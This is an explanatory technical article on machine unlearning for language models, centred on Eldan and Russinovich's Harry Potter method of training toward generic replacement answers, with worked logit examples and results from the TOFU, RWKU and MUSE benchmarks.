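# Unlearning by training a language model toward generic or false replacement answers

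## Replacing knowledge instead of suppressing it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the pressure to do this comes mostly from copyright holders and from privacy law, which in Europe gives people a "right to be forgotten". Some developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would work, but it is usually too expensive. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Meta's Llama 2 7B at over 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Eldan and Russinovich tried to make the model forget the Harry Potter novels using about one hour of fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model.

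Many unlearning methods use additional training to make the unwanted text less probable. Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to produce different text, and a family of later methods builds on that idea.

The forget set holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds data that the model should handle as before. The standard for success is a model retrained from the start without the forget set. Almost no one can afford to train one, as *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out, so researchers settle for a model that behaves approximately like it. If prompted with the name Harry Potter, a retrained model would still continue with something plausible instead of giving no answer. This is the basic argument for replacement, although researchers disagree about what the right answer would be.

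### Scores, probabilities and losses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so no token can lose probability without others gaining it. Suppose the text so far is "Harry Potter's two best friends are" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with invented logits:

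| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability with "Ron" ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 4 | 0.718 | 0 |
| Hermione | 3 | 0.264 | 0.936 |
| a | 0 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| Sarah | −1 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss here is 0.33 if the next token is "Ron" and 4.33 if it is "a". Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

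Sometimes the target is a whole set of probabilities q instead of a single token. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities p lie from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the target gives "a" 60 per cent, "Sarah" 30 and the two old friends 5 each, the divergence from the table's probabilities is 3.31. In replacement methods, such a target is the teacher distribution, the next-token probabilities that the unlearned model learns to imitate. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, also used the divergence to preserve knowledge, by keeping a model's predictions on the retain set close to those it made before unlearning.

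### Suppress, refuse or answer otherwise

In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify current methods by how each trains a model to respond to prompts about the forgotten material.

Suppression makes the model less likely to complete the sentence about Harry's friends with "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger", but does not specify what it should produce instead. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the cross-entropy loss so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" with a reply such as "I do not know the answer". Replacement trains the model to give a different answer. For example, Eldan and Russinovich's finished model completes the sentence with "a talking cat and a dragon".

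Gradient ascent minimises log p(old text), which has no lower bound, so without another constraint, training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the old answer. Refusal and replacement training minimise −log p(new text), which cannot fall below zero, so training toward a given reply has a natural end.

Refusal training shares that stability, but the refusals tend to depend on the form of the question. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, trained Llama 3 8B to reply that it did not know the answer to questions about a famous person. They scored its output from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. The score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model also refused questions about related people and works that it should still have answered, and its score on those dropped from 85.3 to 45.6.

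### "Ron" and "My name is"

Eldan and Russinovich give two examples of suppression going wrong to explain why they chose replacement. In the first, the original model assigns almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione" as the next token after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Gradient ascent starts slowly because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the logit of a nearly certain token barely changes. Once the probability of "Ron" falls far enough, "Hermione" becomes the most likely token.

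The last column of the table shows the switch. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If the suppressed token had probability p_t and the runner-up had p_s, the runner-up ends with p_s / (1 − p_t). The formula assumes that the remaining tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, which, if anything, understates the runner-up's gain. If the logits could move freely, a step against "Ron" would raise every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the logit for "Hermione" would rise about twenty times as much as the logit for "a". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this concentration on the most likely alternative the squeezing effect, and finds that it gets stronger when the suppressed answer is already improbable.

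The same thing happens with whole sentences. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested negative preference optimization (NPO), a method related to gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the old answer becomes unlikely. The forget set included the fact that an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in English. After unlearning, the probability score for the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." To check whether this was an isolated case, they sampled many answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood, and had another language model score how close each was in meaning to the forgotten answer. NPO's answers scored just below the most likely group of paraphrases and well above a retrained model's answers. After plain gradient ascent, the model instead repeated the word "always"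 when asked about another author's parents.

The "Hermione" problem arises only when there is a strong second candidate. Xu and colleagues found that the second-ranked token moved into first place in Llama 2, where several candidates had substantial probability. In a Gemma model with one dominant candidate, suppression spread the probability over random tokens, which avoids the leak but produces nonsense. Zhai and colleagues' form of suppression is less prone to the leak because it flattens the logits of all the leading candidates together, so none of them moves into first place. The example is therefore stronger evidence against lowering one answer at a time than against suppression in general.

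Reversing the loss can also damage a model's understanding of ordinary language. Suppose a passage in the forget set has Harry Potter walk up to someone and say, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". The model can predict that word without knowing the novels, as long as it understands the phrase and who is speaking. A reversed loss still penalises the prediction, which weakens the model's grasp of what "my name is" means. Most tokens in most texts are like this. Zhai and colleagues found that only 25 to 28 per cent of the tokens in one benchmark's forget-set answers carried the sensitive information, so gradient ascent on every token mostly penalises tokens that don't.

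Gradient ascent can severely damage a model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment on Harry Potter material in which gradient ascent raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B to around 10<sup>71</sup>. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so a perfect predictor would score 1.

Training toward a replacement avoids both problems, at least in principle. If the target after "best friends are" is "a", a gradient step raises the logit of "a" and lowers the logits of both "Ron" and "Hermione", with a larger drop for the more likely name. After "My name is", the target can still be a name that suits the speaker. The new difficulty is finding a suitable target for every token or question in the forget set.

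### What can stand in for the old answer

The mildest substitute is a generic continuation. For each token of the Harry Potter novels, Eldan and Russinovich estimate what a model that had never seen the books would predict, which they call the generic prediction. After "Harry Potter studies", it might be "art" or "the sciences". The original passage remains the input, and only the training targets change. The aim is to stop the model from associating Harry's name with magic, without teaching it a new story about him.

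A model can also be trained to make specific false claims. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) have a language model write plausible but different answers to each question in the forget set, then train the model to give those answers while making the true one less likely. They argue that such answers are easier to learn than a stock refusal because they resemble what the model would have said anyway and so require smaller changes to its weights. In the running example, the model might learn that Harry's best friends are called Tom and Alice.

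Training can also use a whole false account, such as an invented biography that gives a real novelist another birthplace, other parents and another career. Ye and colleagues class this with false answers as counterfactual tuning because both train on untrue claims. But a biography makes many claims that ought to agree with one another, which is not a concern with generic continuations.

### The TOFU benchmark

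Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two benchmarks with opposite designs. Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, around 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. The researchers fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, after an early trial without them produced many authors born around 1975 and many titles containing "shadows" or "tides". Fine-tuning puts the facts into a model, and the unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). Because the facts enter only through fine-tuning, producing the retrained model takes little compute. The researchers fine-tune the same base model on the retain set alone.

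The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question it compares five false answers with a reworded version of the true one:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{false answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded true answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponent corrects for the number of tokens. One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro writes in; the true answer is historical fiction, and a false one is romance. A model that still holds the fact assigns a much higher probability to the true answer, so the ratio is small. The answer is reworded because a model may lose the exact sentence from its training but keep the fact.

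Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. Each model has a truth ratio for every forget-set question, and the test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of these ratios. Unlearning counts as successful when the p-value is above 0.05, the conventional threshold, because the distributions then do not differ significantly. Before any unlearning, Maini and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> on the 10 per cent set.

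A p-value needs careful reading because it depends on the number of questions as well as on the difference between the models. The smallest forget set has 40 questions and the largest has 400. For a model before unlearning, Mekala and colleagues report p-values of 1.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> on the small set and 2.2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> on the large one. The test also uses only the probabilities of sentences written in advance, not the text the model generates. In their experiments, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.68 on the large set, but a GPT-4o mini judge gave its answers 0.20 out of 1 for being sensible and consistent with the question.

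Model utility measures performance outside the forget set. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three groups of questions: the retained invented authors, real authors, and world facts. The result is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one very low score lowers it sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give 0.31, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary average.

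In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the smallest forget set, and on the larger sets, the methods that reached high forget quality left the model unusable. Zhai and colleagues have since reported a forget quality of 0.92 for their own method and 0.63 for NPO on the 5 per cent set with Llama 3.1 8B. Utility was 0.62 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.63 for the retrained model. Both methods pass the threshold, so it is no longer much use for judging which method is better.

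### The RWKU benchmark

The RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) benchmark tests whether models can unlearn knowledge they already have. Jin and colleagues chose 200 of the most famous people, ranked by views of their Wikipedia pages. The standard task supplies only a person's name and a model. It includes no forget set or retain set because facts about a celebrity are scattered through the original training data and nobody could collect them all. Jin and colleagues instead had the model write descriptions of the person and trained on those. With gradient ascent on Llama 3, training on these descriptions removed about as much knowledge of the person as training on their Wikipedia page, and it damaged neighbouring knowledge less.

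The test has 13,131 questions, called probes, about the targets: 3,268 sentences with a blank, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts. The nine types of adversarial prompt include role play, multiple choice, questions in other languages and reversed questions whose answer is the target's name. Another 11,379 probes test related knowledge that the model should keep. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Separate tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

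RWKU has no retrained model to compare against. Its forget score measures only how much of the correct answer still appears in the model's output, so a plausible false name and a string of gibberish can get the same score.

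## Deriving a generic prediction from a reinforced model

Eldan and Russinovich need a generic prediction for every token of the Harry Potter novels. Nobody has a model that was never trained on the books, but it is easy to train a model on them further. They make this reinforced model by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 7B chat on the forget set for three more passes. The forget set contains the novels (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them.

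The reinforced model produces Harry Potter content even when the prompt barely hints at it. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and "The scar on his" with "forehead". A token that scores higher in the reinforced model than in the original therefore probably depends on the books, while a token whose score stays the same is a candidate for the generic prediction.

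### The formula

Eldan and Russinovich turn the comparison into a new set of logits:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each v is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and "baseline" means the original model. The difference in the brackets is how much the extra training changed each logit. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. α sets how strongly a rise in a token's logit is penalized, and Eldan and Russinovich use α = 5. The token with the highest resulting value becomes the training label.

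Take the text "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with four possible next tokens and invented logits:

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise | Generic logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9 | 11 | 2 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Hermione | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 |
| his | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tom | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The label is now "his", which could continue as "his friends" or "his teacher". In the baseline, "Ron" and "Hermione" shared over 98 per cent of the probability. After the subtraction they have 1.5 per cent together, and "his" has 72 per cent. The baseline logit for "Ron" was 4 higher than the one for "his", so with α = 5, a rise of just over 0.8 in the reinforced model would have been enough to put "Ron" behind.

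This kind of subtraction gives exactly the right answer if reinforcement moves every logit in proportion to the difference that the original training on the books made, compared with a retrained model. For example, if reinforcement moves every logit by a further fifth of that difference, subtracting five times the movement, without the ReLU, restores the retrained model's logits. *UCD* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that corrects a model's output with the difference between two smaller models. A single α recovers the retrained model when the differences are proportional across all tokens, and a suitable α comes close when the ratio varies within limits. However, fine-tuning is not guaranteed to move logits in proportion.

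### What the ReLU cuts off

Eldan and Russinovich first write the formula without the ReLU, then add it because it seems to give better results. They reason that only increases in logits carry information about the books. Without the ReLU, the formula also raises the logit of every token that reinforcement pushed down. If "London" had a logit of 2 in the baseline and 0 in the reinforced model, its logit would become 2 + 10 = 12, easily making it the top prediction, whereas with the ReLU it stays at 2.

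However, the ReLU makes the label depend on the overall level of the logits, which fine-tuning does not constrain because cross-entropy depends only on probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. A reinforced model with logits of 9, 8, 3 and 2 therefore makes the same predictions as the one in the table, which has logits of 11, 10, 5 and 4. But none of the lower logits exceeds its baseline value, so the ReLU returns zero for all four tokens and the label goes back to "Ron". Without the ReLU, the constant would shift all four results equally and the label would still be "his".

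Converting both sets of logits to log-probabilities first would remove any overall shift between them, but in this example it would also produce the wrong answer. "Ron" gains so much in the reinforced model that the probability of "Hermione" falls from 0.37 to 0.27, even though its logit rises. The formula would then penalise only "Ron" and choose "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich describe their idea as looking for tokens whose probabilities did not increase, but they compare raw logits.

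*DUET* (2026) treats the level of the logits as useful information. It trains the model to match a teacher's largest logits directly, on the grounds that probabilities record only how confident the teacher is in one token relative to another. Its teacher steers toward refusals and expressions of uncertainty, so only the technique is borrowed, not the generic answer.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

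The method can fail because the reinforced model knows the plot better. In Eldan and Russinovich's example, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office eager to tell his friends about a discovery, and the text breaks off at "On his way to find". The baseline might give "Ron" a logit of 9 and "Hermione" 8.5, while the reinforced model gives "Ron" 8.5 and "Hermione" 9. "Hermione" has risen by 0.5, so it loses 2.5 and ends at 6. "Ron" has fallen, so the ReLU leaves it at 9. If "his" and "Tom" are unchanged, the probability of "Ron" rises from 61 to 93 per cent, and the label meant to be generic is the name that the model should forget.

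The other failure occurs when the baseline is already nearly certain of the next token. Given "In the Defense against the Dark Arts class, he felt the scar on his", the original Llama assigns a probability of 1.0000, to four decimal places, to "fore", the first piece of "forehead". Further training barely changes the logit of such a token, as is also true of gradient ascent. If "Ron" and "Hermione" have logits of 14 and 13.5 in both models, the formula subtracts zero from each and the label is still "Ron". A larger α has no effect when the difference is zero. It would help when the difference is small, but it would also magnify every incidental change that fine-tuning made to style or punctuation.

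This failure matters because the baseline is most confident when the prompt names a character or place from the books. The formula works better when the prompt only hints weakly at them. For instance, training on the formula's labels made "Harry Potter" a much less likely continuation of "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was".

### How well it works alone

Eldan and Russinovich tested the reinforced model without the other half of their recipe, which substitutes generic names. They measured the model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books using 300 prompts based on passages from them. GPT-4 sorted the completions, and the score counted a detail unique to Harry Potter five times as heavily as one that was only typical of it, such as an unprompted mention of a wizard. The original model scored 0.290. They report that with reinforcement alone, no combination of settings lowered the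 score by more than "a factor of 0.3", which most naturally means a cut of 30 per cent, to about 0.20. Even if it means a cut to three-tenths of the starting value, about 0.09, the combined recipe lowered the score much further. Reinforcement alone had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", as one would expect where the baseline already gives the correct answer a high probability.

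Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, ran an outside test of a similar method. They fine-tuned one model on the Harry Potter books and related fan-wiki pages, and another on BBC news articles, then made a reinforced copy of each. Their version subtracts probabilities instead of logits, has no ReLU, and corrects the output as the model generates it, without training a new model. They scored word overlap with the true text or answer from 0 to 100:

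| | Exact text to forget | Facts to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, after subtraction | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Books, retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, after subtraction | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| News, retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

When trained to unlearn the books, the model lost their wording but kept nearly all the facts. It lost both in the news test, along with about half of what it should have kept. The result on the books might be good enough for a publisher worried about copied passages, but it is poor for anyone who wants the model to forget facts such as who Harry's friends are.

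Lee and colleagues call their version "Who's Harry Potter" although it substitutes no names, whereas *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes the original method as name substitution followed by imitation, with no reinforced model. A score under that label in a later comparison may therefore come from using only the reinforced model or only name substitution.

### Lowering one logit by a constant

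Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Unmemorization in Large Language Models via Self-Distillation and Deliberate Imagination*, do not use a reinforced model. They assume that the original model's most likely token at each position in the forget set is the memorised one. They add a constant γ to the logits of all the other tokens, which has the same effect as subtracting γ from the memorised token's logit, and train a copy of the model to match the resulting teacher distribution. They call this deliberate imagination, and compare it to a schoolteacher making up a British postcode when asked for an example.

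The subtraction does not depend on any measured rise, so it can displace the memorised token even when the baseline is confident, as long as γ exceeds that token's lead. In the earlier example, setting γ = 10 lowers "Ron" from 9 to −1, but "Hermione" stays at 8.5 and receives 96 per cent of the probability in the teacher distribution. Deliberate imagination therefore trains the model to switch to the runner-up, the same behaviour that made gradient ascent unsuitable for the novels.

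Dong and colleagues tested it on a different problem, where the runner-up matters less. Their forget set was 15,000 passages that models of the GPT family can reproduce word for word. If the secret is a phone number, the second most likely digit gives nothing away. They measured how many three-token sequences the output shared with the memorised passage, and used a score called MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text (higher is better). For the smallest model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters:

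| Method | Overlap with memorised text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Subtracting a fine-tuned copy's logits, α = 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.172 |
| Deliberate imagination, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |

At about the same level of forgetting, deliberate imagination produced much better text than subtraction with a fine-tuned copy. The losses were smaller in larger models. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, overlap fell from 0.389 to 0.089, while MAUVE fell only from 0.800 to 0.774. However, when given the true passage up to some point, that model still predicted the next token correctly 77 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent. Some of those tokens are ordinary grammar that any model would get right, so it is hard to say how much memorised material is left.

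Changing every token also damaged the text more than necessary. Dong and colleagues got a better balance when they trained only on names and other nouns. *SHRED* (2026) also lowers selected logits and trains the model toward its own adjusted predictions, but it offers a way to find such tokens by their low probability instead of a grammatical rule. Across six kinds of memorised text, the less probable half of the tokens consistently included the names, dates and technical terms, while the more probable half was mostly punctuation and common phrases.

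The constant γ is somewhat arbitrary, since the same value may be too small for one token and larger than necessary for another. *Unilogit* (2025) instead aims to give the old token the probability it would have under a uniform guess, and rebuilds the target from the current model during training, but neither change addresses the problem with "Hermione".

### Subtracting a model that knows only the forget set

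Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, return to subtraction but change what they subtract. A reinforced model is a whole language model, so its logits mix knowledge of the books with everything else, and the formula needs the baseline to separate the two. Ji and colleagues train an assistant model that ideally knows the forget set and nothing more. Its training has two parts: it learns to predict the forget set, and it learns to give every token the same probability on the retain set. The final logits are

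$$l_{\text{final}} = l_{\text{original}} - \alpha\, l_{\text{assistant}}$$

If Newton is in the forget set, the assistant gives "physicist" a high logit after "Isaac Newton was a famous", and the subtraction lowers the original model's logit for that word. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant's logits are all equal. Subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the model keeps its original answer. This property causes trouble for the ReLU, but here it protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

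The assistant reuses the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and trains only about 20 million added parameters. On TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, it reached a forget quality of 0.48 with utility unchanged at 0.62. The best competing method reached 0.29 and 0.53. In a Harry Potter test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on 400 excerpts and then applied the assistant. Overlap with the true continuations fell from 8.02 to 0.67 on a scale of 100, slightly below the 0.74 measured before fine-tuning, and average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed at about 67 per cent. The test measures copying of the text, not knowledge of the story, so it does not show whether the weakness that Lee and colleagues found remains.

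The good TOFU result depends heavily on the assistant's training data. When Ji and colleagues used only the original questions and answers, forget quality was 10<sup>−7</sup>. Adding paraphrases raised it to 0.51, presumably because an assistant that has learned only one wording of a fact leaves the fact in place when it is worded differently. They also added false answers for the assistant to treat as unknown, which raised utility from 0.55 to 0.62. The competing methods got worse with the same extra data, so the gain does not come from the data alone.

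The assistant also has to run alongside the original model whenever anyone uses it. The original weights still contain everything the model learned, so anyone who has them can leave the assistant out. Another drawback is that subtraction removes the right answer without choosing a sensible replacement. When asked when and where Newton was born, the combined system at one stage of training replied that he was never born, then described him as an English mathematician and physicist. Later in training, it called him a fictional character. Nothing would lead a model trained without Newton's biography to give either answer.

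### Suppressing the likely alternatives too

A more direct remedy for the "Hermione" problem is to suppress the runner-up as well. Li and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a model can stop giving an answer but still paraphrase it, build two methods on this idea. Both use the model's "beliefs", their term for the outputs to which it currently assigns the highest probability.

The token-level method mixes the old token with the model's own top k predictions:

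$$t = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{old token}) + \lambda\,(\text{top-}k\text{ predictions})$$

Replacement training would teach the model to imitate such a distribution. This method reverses the sign, so training lowers the probability of everything in it. The best settings in one search were λ = 0.2 and k = 10. With k = 2, the same λ and the logits from the first table, the mixture puts about 92 per cent of its weight on "Ron" and 8 per cent on "Hermione".

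If each logit could move independently, the added term would cancel only about a fifth of the push that gradient ascent against "Ron" gives to "Hermione". In real training, however, all tokens share the same weights. Li and colleagues found that the probabilities of the old answer and its likely alternatives fell together throughout, which this simple calculation does not explain.

Their sequence-level method samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, so that training suppresses the paraphrases directly. On TOFU's 10 per cent set, they combined forgetting and utility into a single score. For Llama 3.2 1B, the sequence-level method scored 0.61, the token-level method 0.59 and NPO 0.58. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.63 in the same order, and the retrained model scored 0.65. The advantage over NPO is small on this score, but a language-model judge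 rated both new methods better at avoiding the original meaning and at writing natural sentences.

The individual answers are more mixed. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the token-level model answered that she writes mostly in the Taiwanese dialect, a plausible false answer that nobody had supplied. The sequence-level model's answer also omitted "English" but broke down into strings such as "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". When asked whether another author's books exist in languages other than English, both models still answered that the books exist in many languages, the fact they should have unlearned.

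## Swapping distinctive names for generic ones

Comparing the original model with a reinforced one reveals little when a prompt names a character from the books. For such prompts, Eldan and Russinovich replace the distinctive names with generic ones, record what the original model predicts for the altered passage, and use those predictions as training labels for the unaltered one. For example, the original model favours "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but it is much less likely to predict that word when the prompt uses an ordinary name instead.

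### The dictionary

Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the forget set and asked for a list of the names and expressions peculiar to them. For each one, GPT-4 also had to suggest a substitute that would fit the sentence but was not unique to the books. Every call produced a small dictionary, and together they came to about 1,500 anchored terms. These are some of the entries:

| Anchored term | Generic substitute |
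|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Ron | Tom |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Apparition | Teleportation |
| house-elves | magic servants |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |

Some entries are whole sentences. For example, the password to the Marauder's Map, "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good," becomes a heartfelt promise to cause mischief.

The replacement names stay within the genre. A story about Jon at Mystic Academy is still about a school of magic, so the model can keep writing fantasy without using J.K. Rowling's version of it. When asked to name the emergency transport for stranded wizards, the model answers "Knight Bus" before unlearning and "Magic Express" after it.

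Each term also keeps the same substitute throughout a passage. If Harry became Jon in one sentence and Peter in the next, the original model would predict the continuation of a story with an extra character.

### From the translation to the labels

The method processes the forget set in blocks of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. For example, the dictionary turns "Harry went back to Hogwarts by train" into "Jon went back to Mystic Academy by train", and the baseline then predicts the next token at every position in the translation.

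The original and the translation differ in length, so the program has to track which positions correspond. If every word were one token, "by" would be the sixth token of the original and the seventh of the translation. The label for the word after "Hogwarts" must come from the prediction after "Academy", because the prediction after "Mystic" might well be "Academy", which would make no sense after "Hogwarts". Real tokens complicate this further, because Llama 2 splits "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

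Tokens inside an anchored term have no clear counterpart in the translation, and according to *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, the original method does not train on them. After producing the first token of "Hogwarts", the model can therefore still finish the word, whereas a model never trained on the name should have trouble predicting the rest.

The last step is to train on the original passage. The input keeps "Harry" and "Hogwarts", but the labels are the model's own predictions for the translated story about Jon. In one passage that Eldan and Russinovich print, Hermione clutches at Ron, and the label for "Ron" is "her". Where Harry speaks, the label for his name is "Jack". The label for "Ravenclaw" is "the", and where the characters direct their wands into every corner, the label for "wands" is "gaze". Because the labels are predictions, the label for "Harry" can be "Jack" even though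 the dictionary replaces "Harry" with "Jon".

### Why changing the name inside the model is not enough

A simpler idea would be to replace the model's embedding for "Harry", the list of numbers it first looks up for that token, with the embedding for "Jon". The model would then process "Harry" as it does "Jon", without the associations it learned for Harry.

Eldan and Russinovich reject swapping the embeddings of "Harry" and "Jon" because a user could write "Jon" in the prompt, get Harry's story, and change the name back in the answer. The model's other weights would still contain everything it had learned about the plot.

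The aim is to break the link between Harry and magic, or between Harry and Hogwarts, while the model still knows both terms. The training text therefore mixes names from the books with replacements. The input may mention Hermione and Ron, which would normally lead the model to predict "Harry", but the label is a name from outside the books. Training on such labels across the whole forget set teaches the model not to continue familiar names with the familiar story.

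*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses the same contrast between a real name and a stand-in to measure a model's knowledge. It runs the model on a question and on a version with the identity removed, then subtracts one set of internal activations from the other. The differences for many questions point in similar directions when the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter when it does not. All nine of the paper's measures separated 96 questions about Harry Potter from 100 about TOFU's invented authors, across ten models.

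### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Suppose the novel has Harry walk up to someone and say, "Hi, my name is Harry". In the translation, Jon walks up, and the baseline predicts "Jon" as the name he gives. But the training input still begins with Harry, so the label teaches the model that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's completions inconsistent. Gradient ascent also goes wrong on this kind of sentence, but it does so by penalising the right name.

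The method uses two remedies. Once an anchored term has appeared in a block, its later occurrences no longer count toward the loss, so the model isn't trained on the word after "my name is". The method also lowers the scores of substitutes for terms that have already appeared. After Harry has appeared, "Jon" is therefore less likely to become the label at other points where the translated story would naturally mention him.

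Eldan and Russinovich do not report how much inconsistency remained. The first remedy also removes some of the training signal, because only the first occurrence of a name in a block contributes to training. The names most closely tied to the books, such as those of main characters, lose the most signal because they can occur many times in a block.

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* changes the substitute name back to the original in the predictions. Without that step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the substitute for Dany Robin gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

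### Combining the two methods

The complete recipe uses both the dictionary and the reinforced model:

1. Run the reinforced model on the original block.
2. Translate the block, run the baseline on the translation, and match up the positions.
3. Subtract the reinforcement offset from the baseline's logits.
4. Take the token with the highest result as the label, subject to the rules about repeated names, and fine-tune the baseline on the original text.

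In symbols:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

This differs slightly from the formula in Eldan and Russinovich's main text, which they explain as a comparison of two models given the same passage. In their published algorithm, the reinforced model receives the original passage and the baseline model receives the translation.

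The change matters when the translation still gives the answer away. Consider "In the Defense against the Dark Arts class, he felt the scar on his". A new name for the class leaves the scar in place, so the baseline might still guess "forehead", whose first token is "fore". With invented logits and α = 5:

| Next token | Baseline on original | Baseline on translation | Reinforced on original | Result if both models read the original for the difference | Result with the published algorithm |
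|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fore | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 25 = −16 |
| hand | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Extra training has not changed the logit for "fore", so comparing logits on the original text leaves nothing to subtract, and the label stays "fore". The published algorithm compares 14 with 9 and subtracts five times the gap, which makes the label "hand". In the real experiment, the probability of "fore" after this prompt fell from 1.00 to 0.19 over 120 training steps, while that of "hand" rose from zero to 0.62.

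However, the subtraction now also penalises words that are more likely under the reinforced model only because the two texts differ. After "my name is", the reinforced model gives "Harry" a high logit because Harry is speaking, while the baseline gives it a low one because its text is about Jon. The formula counts this gap as knowledge of the novels, even though the name was predictable from the sentence. The rules about repeated names therefore become more important.

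### Training and cost

Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 7B chat on these labels for two passes through the forget set. They say about 150 gradient steps are enough, and publish results for up to 120 steps. They also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model they had first trained on the same material, and describe the results as very similar without giving figures.

The two researchers report one hour of processor time, but Microsoft, where both worked, lists half an hour on four processors for the released model, which is two hours in total. Neither figure seems to include training the reinforced model or the calls to GPT-4. Even several times as much computation would be tiny compared with the original training.

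### How the familiarity score works

Eldan and Russinovich produced each of the 300 prompts in the familiarity test by giving GPT-4 a 300-word excerpt from the novels and asking for an unfinished sentence that a reader of the series could complete. Some prompts name the main characters, while others contain only a hint such as a three-headed dog or a scar.

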